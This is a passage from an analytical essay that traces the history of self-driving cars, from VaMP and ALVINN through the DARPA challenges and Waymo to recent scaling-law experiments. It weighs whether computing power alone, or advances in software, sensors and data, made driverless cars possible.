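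By 1995 VaMP was already analysing every image its cameras delivered, at the standard European video rate of 25 a second, so a faster computer would not have given it more images to analyse. But Dickmanns considered city traffic out of reach because of "scene complexity and computing performance required". He also described colour and texture analysis as very demanding of processing power, so the lack of colour was partly a computing problem. As a remedy, he planned to combine a colour camera and two wide-angle cameras with faster Pentium Pro processors.

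VaMoRs comes fairly close to a test of computing power alone, because the van received several generations of processors while its core method of estimating positions stayed the same. By 1992 it could drive on minor unsealed roads at up to 50 km/h and recognise hills, and later it could also turn onto crossroads of unknown width. This progress came from faster chips, although the group also improved the cameras and added motion sensors. The two vehicles had driven about 10,000 km by themselves by 1997, which is far too little to measure their safety, since American drivers now average about 850,000 km between police-reported crashes.

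### ALVINN and the drive across America

Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a neural network to steer without giving it a model of the road. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes an end-to-end network with three layers that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a steering direction. He trained it on simulated pictures of roads.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau later cut the training to under five minutes of watching a human drive a converted Chevrolet van. This imitation learning had the drift problem described earlier, because someone who drives well never shows the network how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each recorded image so that the van seemed to be off course, and paired it with the steering that would bring the van back. Making these images took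 very little computing, and they gave the network its only examples of recovery.

ALVINN learned to follow paved and unpaved single-lane roads, and wider roads with and without lane markings. VisionBib's bibliography *15.3.25 CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC* notes that it ran on real highways in light traffic at 55 mph. But a network trained on one kind of road was unreliable on another. Dickmanns, a rival, pointed out that the neural networks of the time controlled either steering or speed while a human controlled the other, and that they used images of about 1,000 pixels, compared with about 80,000 in his own cars.

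ALVINN's thousand-pixel images could show the edges of a road but hardly a distant pedestrian. More computing power would have allowed larger images and a larger network, which Nvidia engineers used when they revived the idea in 2016. But a larger network also needs more varied examples than five minutes of driving can provide, and faster processors would not have supplied them. ALVINN therefore partly supports the view that computing power alone was enough.

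In July 1995 Pomerleau and his colleague Todd Jochem travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of some 2,850 miles, while they worked the pedals. The steering program was RALPH, a successor to ALVINN that didn't use a neural network to find the road and needed only a portable computer to run. RALPH redrew part of the camera image as if from above, tried several possible curvatures for the road, and chose the one that best straightened the lane markings and other features running along it.

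The group that had pioneered learned steering made its most famous journey with a hand-designed method. This fits Sutton's observation that built-in human knowledge helps in the short term, when computing is scarce. A high percentage of automatic driving may cover only a small part of the driving task. RALPH kept a car in its lane, while VaMP, with a slightly lower percentage, also handled speed and surrounding traffic.

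### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, with a limit of ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set out, and none got farther than 7.4 miles. In October 2005, with the prize doubled, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The best distance had risen about eighteenfold in 19 months, while computing power, at the rate of growth Dickmanns described, would have roughly doubled.

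The best vehicle in the 2004 race was Sandstorm, a Humvee from Carnegie Mellon. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) says the team designed its computing "to ensure that computational power would not limit performance". The team ended up with more computing power than it could use. The largest of the eight computers, a four-processor Itanium machine, was meant to simulate the truck's motion over the terrain ahead, but the team ran out of time to write the planning software and left the machine out of the race.

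Their account of the race reads as a list of software faults. Sandstorm hit three fence posts, although its laser scanner had correctly detected the first two. The planner placed each obstacle where the current laser line crossed the path, so the path bent to one side only after the post. The truck pushed against the third post for almost two minutes before knocking it over. Later it hit a boulder because its pre-planned route ran about a metre left of the road's centre and the permitted corridor had narrowed to a metre, leaving the software no room to steer away.

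The truck's run ended at a hairpin bend, where a filter discarded good laser data because the pre-planned path contained a sharp angle. The truck continued on satellite positioning alone. Positioning error, the angular path and a tendency to cut corners together took it 1.5 to 2 metres too far left, and its wheels slipped off the edge. Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) reports that the vehicle had already lost its sensors along with a fender, but the builders' detailed log records working laser data up to the bend. Nothing in this sequence suggests that processing was too slow.

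#### Stanley's terrain analysis

The 2005 winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg from Stanford. Its team decided from the start to treat the race as a software problem (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006, *Stanley*). Five laser scanners on the roof pointed forward and down, each sweeping a single line across the ground. As the car moved, the software assembled these lines into a three-dimensional map. The simplest way to find obstacles in such a map is to look for neighbouring points whose heights differ by more than a threshold, such as 15 centimetres.

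This rule fails because the car's measurement of its own tilt is never exact. An error of half a degree shifts the measured height of a point 30 metres away by about 26 centimetres, enough to make flat road look like an obstacle. In Stanford's tests, the rule marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles.

Thrun and colleagues noticed that the error grew with the time between the two laser readings, because the estimate of the car's tilt drifts. They therefore replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic one, which reports an obstacle only if

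P(|*Z*₁ − *Z*₂| > *δ*) > *α*

Here *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the heights of the two points, *δ* is the height threshold and *α* is a chosen level of confidence. The uncertainty in the height difference, measured as a variance, grows in proportion to the time between the readings. A large height difference between two nearly simultaneous readings is therefore good evidence of a rock, but the same difference between readings taken further apart may only be drift.

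To set the parameters, a person drove the car over clear ground. The program treated the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles, then adjusted the parameters so that the rule separated the two as well as possible. This tuning reduced false obstacles from 12.6% to 0.002% of the drivable area. The rule still marked almost the same share of off-road ground as obstacles, so it had not simply stopped detecting them.

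The new rule needs only two stored measurements for each square of the map, so it takes little computation. Running the old rule on a faster computer would still have produced the imaginary walls. Positioning systems accurate enough to avoid the problem existed, but they cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Stanley also learned during the race. Its lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough for safe driving up to 25 mph, but the team thought Stanley would need to reach 35 mph. A camera could cover a longer distance, but the software had no fixed description of a desert road to look for in the image. It therefore took a patch of ground that the lasers had found drivable, located it in the camera image, learned its colours, and looked for the same colours up to 70 metres ahead. It could adapt from pavement to grass in under a second.

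This learned road detection controlled only the car's speed, not its steering. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without it, Stanley would still have completed the course, but in about 7 hours 5 minutes instead of 6 hours 54. Sandstorm, which was racing again, might then have won.

#### Was it sensor fusion?

Miller gives a popular explanation for the leap between the races, crediting "sensor fusion", which combines lidar, camera and radar data into one consistent picture. He acknowledges that Sandstorm had carried the same kinds of sensor, but says Stanley combined them better, using radar when dust blocked the other sensors. The builders gave a different explanation in their papers.

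| | Sandstorm, March 2004 | Stanley, October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers on board | Eight, the largest unused | Six, of which two idle and one only recording data |
| Sensors for seeing the terrain | Lidar, stereo cameras, radar | Lidar, one camera, radar |
| Sensors that guided it in the race | Lidar | Lidar, with the camera for speed only |
| Basis for avoiding obstacles | The current laser line | A map built from many laser lines |
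| Distance covered | 7.4 miles | 132 miles |

Stanley's radar was off during the race. It had worked well in testing, but its connection to the computer kept failing, and the team judged it more of a risk than a help. They had also tried stereo cameras but left them out because they added little to the lasers. Combining different sensors mainly raised Stanley's top speed.

Miller has a point in a narrower sense. Stanley built a map by combining laser readings taken at different moments with estimates of its own position, and Sandstorm's builders concluded after their defeat that planning from such a map was "essential". The important kind of fusion was combining readings over time, which software did. Carnegie Mellon's two 2005 vehicles used radar together with lidar and finished second and third, so using radar wasn't a mistake.

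The other entrants' results are also evidence against computing power as the cause. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) lists the distance each of the 23 finalists traveled, and at least 21 of them beat the best distance of 2004. One of them, CajunBot, went 17 miles. Wilson's *CajunBot* describes algorithms efficient enough for a single Pentium 4 machine to handle all the vehicle's computation.

Comparing distances exaggerates the improvement, however. A DARPA manager told Route Fifty that the 2004 course became much harder after the first five miles, with steep, narrow slopes and a switchback. Engadget's *Grand Challenge Hijinks* (2004) quotes DARPA's summary of the failures, which lists one vehicle stuck in an embankment at mile 6.7, near where Sandstorm stopped. The 2005 course began on a dry lake bed, and its worst mountain pass came at the end. Some cars may have gone further in 2005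 simply because the difficult part came later, though this can't explain how five got through the pass.

Better evidence comes from vehicles that improved between the two races. Sandstorm, the truck that had stuck at mile 7.4, completed the 2005 course at an average of 18.6 mph. Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, drove an average of about one mile before a human had to intervene in December 2004, and 20 miles by July 2005. It drove the last 418 miles before the September qualifying event without a failure. Nine months is too short for faster processors to account for this improvement, and Stanford's team attributed its success to machine learning and extensive testing.

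The races are therefore strong evidence that, by 2004, software and testing were the bottleneck in desert driving. They are much weaker evidence about the decade before. At Dickmanns's rate, computing power grew a hundredfold between 1995 and 2005, and Stanley's software might have been far too slow on VaMP's computers. Even in 2005, Stanley's planner considered only how far to move sideways and how quickly, because it needed a simple search to run in real time. Stanley also had an easier task than VaMP in one respect, because nothing on the course moved except other robots, and officials paused a slower vehicle before another overtook it. Thrun and colleagues wrote that Stanley could not drive in traffic.

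### The Urban Challenge and the rotating lidar

In November 2007 DARPA moved its contest to a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic law among other robots and human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course. Carnegie Mellon's Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe with ten dual-core processors, came first and Stanford's Junior came second. Both were modular systems, and Boss used rules written by engineers to decide whose turn it was at an intersection.

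Stanley's sensors had a weakness in traffic. A downward-pointing laser that sweeps a single line can scan the rest of the scene only as the car moves. When the car waits at a stop line, the laser keeps measuring the same strip of road, and an approaching vehicle may not cross that strip until it is very close.

In 2004, Urmson and colleagues wrote that scanning lidars could generally collect dense data in only one plane. Flash lidars, which capture a whole scene at once, had too short a range, and lidars that scanned in two directions were too slow.

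David Hall, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, had entered the 2004 race with stereo cameras. He then got round the problem by building a lidar with 64 lasers, each aimed at a slightly different angle above or below the horizontal. The head spins about ten times a second while the lasers fire, so it measures around a million points a second in every direction, even when the car is standing still. The lidar has to time the light's return precisely, because light travels to an object 30 metres away and back in about 200 nanoseconds, and an error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

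Hall's own entry, Team DAD, used a prototype in the 2005 race and went only 26 miles, but two years later five of the six finishers had a Velodyne unit on the roof. On Junior, it did the main job that five scanners had done on Stanley. Boss had 11 lidars, including the Velodyne, along with cameras and four radars. Miller says these sensors cost more than $250,000, and he credits them with letting Boss detect a car partly hidden behind another at an intersection.

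Virginia Tech's Odin, which came third, was the only finisher without the rotating lidar. It used lidars that scanned a few layers at once. The 2007 course therefore did not require the rotating lidar, although it may have required lidar of some kind. The question is harder for city driving with passengers, and Tesla now disputes the need for any lidar.

The lidar's origins also count against the weak compute-only account, which holds that cheap computing made the inventions inevitable. A prize contest prompted a loudspeaker maker to develop the lidar, and the advance was an arrangement of lasers, detectors and a motor. Fast processors helped handle the lidar's million points a second, but cheaper computing alone seems unlikely to have led to this design.

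Lidar prices have kept falling since the drop from $75,000 to about $500 described earlier. In late 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced a lidar that would sell for under $200 in 2025. These cheap models generally face in one direction, so a car needs several to cover every direction.

### VaMP's software on a modern computer

Case histories are a good way to identify what stopped a particular machine, but when a failure ends a run, no one learns what would have gone wrong next. Sandstorm might have run short of computing power at mile 50 if it had got that far. The 1995 drive is more informative because a human could take over at each failure and then hand control back. Dickmanns came away with a list of problems, and computing was one of several limits.

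These records don't show how VaMP would perform with a modern computer, but a faster computer alone would probably help little. The same program with the same cameras would finish analysing each image almost at once, wait for the next one, and have the same trouble with construction sites and cars cutting in.

A fairer test would keep the 4-D method and use the extra computing for colour, finer images and more detailed models of other road users. Dickmanns expected a great deal from such improvements. Their effect without learned perception is unknown, because engineers had also changed the sensors and methods by the time they had computers thousands of times faster.

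## Historical evidence from Google's project to the first driverless rides

In 2009 about a dozen Google engineers fitted a Toyota Prius with off-the-shelf sensors and a PC to see how hard it would be to make the car drive itself (University of Michigan, *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"*, 2025). Several had come from the DARPA races, including Dmitri Dolgov, who had written part of the planner for Stanford's car Junior and is now co-chief executive of Waymo.

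### Ten routes of 100 miles

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the team to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California, each from start to finish without human intervention. Dolgov described one route, over all the freeways and bridges of the San Francisco Bay Area, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dmitri Dolgov* (late 2020). Other routes followed mountain roads around Lake Tahoe or ran through downtown Palo Alto and San Francisco. The team finished the first route in December 2009 and the last about nine months later, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020).

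By 2010, two years before AlexNet, Google's cars could drive 100 miles of varied public roads using older methods and a computer of the time, without deep learning. In George and Dolgov (2024), *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver*, Dolgov recalls that the machine learning of those years consisted of decision trees and of computer vision built on hand-designed features.

But the team had to succeed on each route only once. Even if it had picked its 1,000 miles at random, driving them all without help would show with 95% confidence only that the car needed help less than once in about 330 miles. American drivers go more than a thousand times as far between police-reported crashes. Brad Templeton suggested in *Google robocar breakthrough* (2010) that a finished product should go ten million miles between accidents.

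By October 2010 the project's cars had covered 140,000 miles and had one accident, when another driver hit one of them from behind at a traffic light, according to Robohub's *Google's self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). That record didn't settle the matter either, because the distance was only about a quarter of the average between human crashes and the cars had people at the wheel who could step in.

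### Why the public waited ten more years

Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, described it in October 2010 as "very much in the experimental stage" (The Next Web, 2010). The team then spent about three years on a system to assist human drivers on freeways. Around 2013 it switched to fully driverless cars because, Dolgov says, building one is fundamentally different from building a driver-assistance system. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the years spent on driver assistance.

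In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode from a park to a doctor's office with nobody driving, according to X, the Google laboratory that housed the project. The car had no steering wheel or pedals. Dolgov says the team made such trips only a few times, on a fixed route in Austin, Texas. The team began regular driverless operation in October 2017, covering 100 miles on the first day. For some of those miles, a person sat in the driver's seat but could not take over. By late 2020 members of the public could ride with nobody in the driver's seat.

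So a car could make a driverless trip about five years before the public could hail one. The team spent much of the decade reducing rare failures and gathering evidence that it had done so. Several new ingredients helped:

| Date | Ingredient | Problem it solved | Could more computing alone have solved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | HD maps, with lidar to find the car's place in them | Keeping to the right lane and knowing the layout ahead | Partly: a faster computer could work out the layout, but only where the sensors can see it |
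| From 2009 | Large labelled image collections | Too few examples to train large networks | No: people had to supply the labels |
| 2012–2013 | Convolutional networks trained on graphics processors | Hand-designed features that recognised pedestrians poorly | Largely, once the labels existed |
| 2015 | Cascades of small and large networks | Accurate networks that were too slow for a moving car | Yes, but after a wait of perhaps 14 years |
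| By 2016 | Simulation at scale | Too few road miles to test each new version | No: it also needed realistic models of other road users |
| From 2017 | Transformers | Predicting what other people will do | Unknown |

### How a car finds itself on a map

Google's engineers sent out manually driven cars to record each road before the software drove on it. To make an HD map, software lines up the laser scans from these drives and stores how strongly each small square of ground reflects the laser. White paint reflects more light than asphalt, so lane lines stand out. People and software then add information the scans don't contain, such as which signal controls which lane.

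When a self-driving car later uses the road, it starts with a rough position from satellites, its wheels and its motion sensors. It lays its newest laser scan over the stored map, tries small shifts in every direction, and keeps the position where the light and dark squares match best. If the rough position could be off by up to two metres in each direction, checking every ten centimetres means trying 41 × 41 = 1,681 positions. Once the car has located itself, it can predict its next position much more closely, and if that prediction is good to 20 centimetres, it has to try only 25 positions. Dickmanns reduced computation in the same way, by predicting first and searching nearby.

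This replaced the older practice of following whatever lane markings the camera could detect at that moment. It also simplified recognition, since software given a traffic light's location needs to examine only that part of the image.

A map can help a self-driving car even if the on-board computer is powerful enough to work out lanes and signals for itself. Waymo treats the map as one more input alongside the sensors and finds it particularly useful in poor visibility. A map can also show a lane hidden behind a bus, which a faster processor can't detect. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, overlooked this kind of help when he argued in 2019 that such a computer made maps pointless. As Miller recounts, Musk thought that a car that needs an HD map will break down when the road changes, and that a map is a waste of time for a car that doesn't need one.

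HD maps fit the weak enabling-advances account best. They let Google drive complicated streets in 2010 with modest computers, but Google had to survey every street first. The camera-only services of the 2020s offer evidence on whether developers could have skipped the maps by waiting for better computers.

### Pedestrian detection after AlexNet

Axios reports that Google's early software used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect when a light turned green. After 2012 the car team worked with the company's deep-learning group, Google Brain, to replace the hand-designed features for detecting pedestrians with convolutional networks. Dolgov says in Waymo's *EmTech Digital Recap* (2019) that the error rate fell by a factor of about 100 in a very short time. Engineers could also use the older system's output as training data for its successor.

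Dolgov gave no test set for that figure, and it concerns classification, or deciding whether a patch of an image shows a pedestrian. Detection is harder because the software must also find the right patch among roughly 100,000 candidates. Google's published detection results were good but less dramatic. In *Real-Time Pedestrian Detection With Deep Network Cascades*, Angelova, Krizhevsky and colleagues (2015) tested their detector on the Caltech benchmark, about ten hours of video from a moving car. Alex Krizhevsky had built AlexNet, and two of his coauthors worked at Google X.

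The score is the share of pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall that a detector misses. It is averaged over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. The speeds below may come from different machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Detector | Pedestrians missed | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| VeryFast, hand-designed features | about 50% | 100 |
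| WordChannels, hand-designed features | 42.3% | 16 |
| SpatialPooling, hand-designed features | 29.0% | 0.13 |
| Google's cascade, Caltech training data | 31.1% | 15 |
| Google's cascade, extra training data | 26.2% | 15 |

The best hand-designed method in the table missed slightly fewer people than Google's network trained only on the Caltech data. But it took nearly eight seconds per image, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel about 100 metres. Google's contribution was to combine similar accuracy with usable speed.

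The system was fast because it rejected easy patches before they reached its large network. That network, modelled on AlexNet, would have taken about 40 seconds to examine every candidate patch. Angelova and colleagues put a tiny network in front of it, which made the system 80 times as fast. They then put an even quicker filter, built on hand-designed features, in front of both networks. Only about 1,400 patches per image got past the filter, and the whole process took 67 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

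That is a roughly 600-fold speed-up from rearranging the calculation. At the rate Dickmanns described, tenfold every five years, hardware improvements would have taken about 14 years to provide the same gain. A companion paper by Angelova, Krizhevsky and Vanhoucke, *Pedestrian Detection with a Large-Field-Of-View Deep Network*, reported a speed-up of more than 60-fold from training one network to judge 16 positions at once, and the gain appeared on both ordinary and graphics processors.

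Training data also mattered. With the same design, adding two more public collections of pedestrian images cut the miss rate from 31.1% to 26.2%. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, instead of from random parameters, reduced it by another 3.27 percentage points. These gains depended on human labour that a faster computer would not have replaced. In the Caltech collection alone, people drew about 350,000 boxes marking some 2,300 different pedestrians, according to *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018).

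A detector that misses a quarter of pedestrians is far from safe by itself, although a robotaxi's cameras capture each person in many successive images and the car also has lidar and radar. The 2018 detector missed 6.45% of pedestrians on the original labels and 4.36% on a corrected set. *SADet* (2020) missed 3.8% on corrected labels while processing 20 images a second. Camera-based detection improved greatly between Mahan's ride and the public service.

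### The graphics processor and the hardware lottery

The convolutional network was an old idea by 2012. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, note that such networks had been in commercial use for over twenty years. They attribute the sudden spread to two developments, large labelled datasets and graphics processors. (They worked at Nvidia, which makes graphics processors.)

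Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, explains why the idea took so long to catch on. Researchers had published a deep convolutional network by 1982 and combined it with the modern training method in 1989. Training such a network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, and many of those multiplications can be done at once. An ordinary processor handles instructions largely in sequence and fetches its data through a single channel, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory. Graphics processors perform many simple calculations at once because video games require it. In the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks, a development Hooker calls a "hardware fluke".

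Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" to mean that a research idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. She gives the example of Google using 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images in 2012. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

This comparison lends some support to the view that computing power alone was enough. Ordinary processors could already do the required arithmetic, and graphics processors mainly did it faster. Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, so their success on faster hardware is some evidence that old methods needed only more computing power.

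The same history also supports the enabling-advances account. Ordinary processors became about a thousand times as fast between 1980 and 2010, yet deep networks remained a minority interest for nearly all of that time. A different chip design changed that. Engineers had tried to build special hardware for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but too few customers wanted it to pay for repeated redesigns. Gamers later paid for the chips that worked, and without video games the same computing might have arrived much later or at a much higher price.

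A highly parallel chip of some kind was nearly indispensable inside the car, because a company can't put 16,000 cores there as it can in a data centre. This was true even if such a chip only saved money in training. Chips designed specially for cars came later.

The timing fits the weak compute-only account fairly well. Hooker cites several groups that ran neural networks on graphics processors between 2004 and 2010, before AlexNet, so someone was likely to succeed once the chips were cheap. This makes it look inevitable that researchers would use the chips, but it doesn't show that the chips themselves were bound to be developed.

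Hooker's argument also limits what anyone can infer from the method that succeeded. She describes capsule networks, a newer vision architecture that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors. Some other method might have driven cars equally well if different chips had been cheap. She acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

### ALVINN's idea on 2016 hardware

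Bojarski and colleagues came close to repeating the ALVINN experiment. They too trained a network to steer directly from camera images, and they credited Pomerleau's work as an inspiration. They wrote that 25 years of advances let them apply "far more data and computational power" to the task.

| | ALVINN | Nvidia's network (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Fully connected, three layers | Convolutional, nine layers |
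| Connections | About 37,000 in the 1988 design | About 27 million |
| Parameters | About 37,000 in the 1988 design | About 250,000 |
| Human driving recorded for training | Under five minutes per road type | About 72 hours |
| Computers | Workstations in a van | Nvidia DevBox for training, Nvidia Drive PX in the car |
| What it controlled | Steering | Steering |
| Driving result | Highways at 55 mph in light traffic | Steered about 98% of the time on a typical local trip |

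This isn't a pure test of computing power, because the architecture also changed, as the rows for connections and parameters show. In ALVINN, every connection had its own parameter. Nvidia's network had about 700 times as many connections but only about seven times as many parameters, because convolution uses each parameter in many places. A fully connected network with 27 million connections would have had 27 million parameters, and 72 hours of driving might not have been enough to set them well. Nobody reported training an enlarged ALVINN on the same recordings, so the separate effects of computing, data and architecture remain unknown.

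Pomerleau had shifted and rotated images to teach ALVINN how to recover from mistakes, and the Nvidia engineers used much the same method. They mounted extra cameras to the left and right, warped the images to create further off-centre views, and paired each view with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. The warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars and trees, but the network still learned to steer. It also learned to detect the edges of roads, although nobody had labelled them.

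An intermediate attempt, a DARPA project about ten years before Nvidia's car, shows how much improved after the 1990s. The project's toy-sized car had learned from hours of human driving but crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. Nvidia's car completed ten miles of a New Jersey motorway without an intervention and could also follow local roads in the rain.

The 98% figure flatters the system, however. In their simulator, Bojarski and colleagues counted each human intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy:

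autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / total time in seconds) × 100%

If takeovers on the road also lasted six seconds, 98% would mean one takeover every five minutes. The 98% also excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another. RALPH had reached about the same percentage on a much longer trip in 1995, though mostly on easier highways.

More computing would not have enabled this network to drive a robotaxi. It had no output for braking or accelerating, so a human had to control the speed. It took one image at a time, and a single image can't show how fast an oncoming van is moving. The engineers had also discarded every recording in which the driver changed lanes or turned. At the left turn in Mesa, the network would have had no information about where the passenger wanted to go.

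Adding those abilities requires different inputs, outputs and training examples. The experiment is good evidence that ALVINN's approach to lane following improved greatly with more data, more computing and a better architecture. It hardly tests whether more computing power alone would have been enough for the rest of driving.

### Testing each new version in a simulator

Companies also had to establish that their software was safe, and to do so again after every update. Dolgov says this takes closed-loop tests. To be 95% confident that a new version crashes less often than the national average for human drivers, a team would need about 1.6 million miles without a crash. By October 2016 Google's cars had driven a total of two million miles on public roads, while its simulator was covering more than three million miles every day, according to Fortune (2016).

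A simulator also lets engineers reuse rare events. On a 45 mph road in Phoenix, a cyclist on the pavement fell into the path of a Waymo car, and the test driver braked and swerved in time. Engineers then found in simulation that the software would have made the same manoeuvre. They can turn one such incident into thousands of variations by changing, for example, when the cyclist falls.

More computers can produce more simulated miles, but those miles are useful only if the simulation is realistic. Dolgov lists three requirements: simulated sensor readings must look right, other road users must behave as people do, and rare events must occur about as often as in reality. The second is especially awkward because a realistic simulated pedestrian requires a good model of how pedestrians behave, which the self-driving car also needs. Waymo improved the simulation and the car's software together,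 using data from its cars on the road.

Transformers brought better models of behaviour. Dolgov says that attempts to use convolutional networks beyond perception had "interesting but limited success". He credits the transformer, which appeared in 2017, with allowing machine learning to spread to prediction, planning and simulation. He compares a sequence of movements to a sentence, because each step depends on the one before and on the wider context.

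But the dates make it unlikely that the first driverless rides depended on transformers. Mahan's ride took place two years before transformers were introduced, and regular driverless running began only months after. In late 2020 Dolgov still described using them to predict behaviour as a new and active line of research, while he called convolutional networks for detecting objects "more mature". A defender of the strong enabling-advances account can still argue that robotaxis needed transformers to spread to many cities.

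## Experiments that scale data, model size and training compute

Since 2024 several companies have run experiments that isolate some of the effects of computing, data and architecture, which are hard to separate in the historical record. They train the same network architecture many times with different amounts of data, parameters or training compute, and fit a scaling law to the errors.

Each of these experiments measures how much one modern architecture improves with scale. All the networks are transformers or recent convolutional networks, so the results can't show whether a method from the 1990s would have improved in the same way. They are better evidence of how much further scale alone can improve today's methods.

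### Waymo's equal-compute experiment

In the largest of these experiments, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 transformers, each with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours (about 5.6 million miles) of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025).

The networks take their input from Waymo's perception software, which converts camera images and lidar readings into the position, size and speed of each road user. Each network receives five seconds of this history, along with lane lines and traffic-light states, and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. It picks each small movement from a fixed list, as a language model picks each word from a vocabulary. Its loss is high when it gave a low probability to what people actually did.

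Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples, so on a fixed compute budget, a network with twice as many parameters can train on only about half as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues chose seven budgets, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest, and trained networks of many sizes at each. The smallest networks did badly because they had too few parameters to represent the patterns in the data, and the largest did badly because they had trained on too few examples. The losses at each budget, plotted against network size, form a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point shows the best network size for that budget.

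The formula behind this method splits the error into three parts:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training examples. The term with *A* shrinks as the network grows, the term with *B* shrinks as the data grows, and *E* is the irreducible error. With a fixed compute budget, increasing either *N* or *D* too much leaves the other too small and its term large.

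The best number of parameters grew in proportion to *C*^0.63 (±0.08 on the exponent) and the best number of examples to *C*^0.44 (±0.06), where *C* is training compute. With ten times as much compute, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. A company that buys more computers without recording more driving will soon be using the computers inefficiently.

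The best driving network had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model trained with the same amount of compute. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a network needs many examples to cover the less common situations. Driving may also depend more on spatial reasoning than on stored knowledge, which takes up many parameters. Small networks run quickly, so Waymo's cars can get much of the benefit of extra training compute without a much larger on-board computer.

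Another experiment used more computation after training, by having a network generate 8 to 1,024 possible futures for the same scene and then grouping them. A small network that generated many futures could match a larger one that generated few. Beyond a certain point, though, extra futures added little, and the larger network performed better with the same amount of computation.

#### A curve that bends

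A pure power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Waymo's losses fell steadily as compute grew, but the points curved away from a straight line. A power law plus a constant, the irreducible error, fitted them much better.

This constant's implications for robotaxis depend on its cause. Part of it may come from unpredictability, since nobody can be certain whether an oncoming driver will yield. That needn't limit safety, because a careful driver allows for both possibilities. But the training data may also be responsible. Each example covers 16 seconds and begins only 1.5 seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring examples overlap by about 90%.

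Baniodeh and colleagues also suspect that the floor comes from limited inputs, because the perception software passes only basic facts about the scene to the planner. These include a pedestrian's position and speed, for example, but not where she is looking. If they are right, more training compute won't remove the floor, and engineers would have to redesign the system so that richer sensor information reaches the planner.

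### What another thousand hours of driving is worth

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines how much more driving a company must record to reduce a driving network's error by a given amount. The Nvidia team included Mariusz Bojarski, lead author of the company's 2016 lane-following paper. Their network takes a camera image, the car's current motion and an instruction, such as to turn left ahead, and outputs a path for the next three seconds. They trained it on ten datasets, each twice the size of the last, from 16 hours of driving to 8,192.

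The error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds, scaled so that the largest value is 1. The fitted curve is

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours the second term has shrunk to 0.038, so the error is 0.581, which corresponds to about 0.91 metres. To cut that by 1%, the second term has to fall from 0.0383 to 0.0325, and this takes about one and a half times as many hours. Each further gain costs much more, because the second term has less left to give:

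| Reduction in error | Extra hours of driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 273,000 |
| 6% | more than 3 million |
| 6.6% or more | no amount is enough |

Naumann and colleagues calculated the first three rows, and the last two follow from their formula. Even infinite data could remove only the formula's second term, so the limit is 6.6% (0.038 is 6.6% of 0.581). A large fleet could record 273,000 hours, since Waymo's experiment used more than that, but the extra data would improve accuracy by only about five centimetres.

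These figures are probably too optimistic. When Naumann and colleagues fitted a curve to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192. The constant is also uncertain. It was zero, meaning no lower limit on the error, when the curve was fitted to the five smallest datasets, but rose to 0.79 metres when a sixth was added.

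The 6.6% limit also depends on the size of the network. Naumann and colleagues replaced the image-processing part, which had 11.2 million parameters, with a 24.3-million-parameter version of the same design. The larger network matched the smaller one's lowest error with only about 3,000 hours of recorded driving, 63% less than the smaller one needed. For lane changes alone, it needed 78% less. This is good evidence that computing power matters, because a bigger network of a known type replaced about 5,000 hours of driving data. The 6.6% limit therefore applies to the smaller network, and we can infer little from it about the limits of learning from cameras in general.

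Average error can hide improvements in the difficult parts of driving. In one comparison, adding left and right cameras reduced the error on turns and lane changes by 4–5% but hardly changed the overall average, because lane keeping makes up about 92% of the data and a single forward camera is enough for it.

### Is data or computing the bottleneck?

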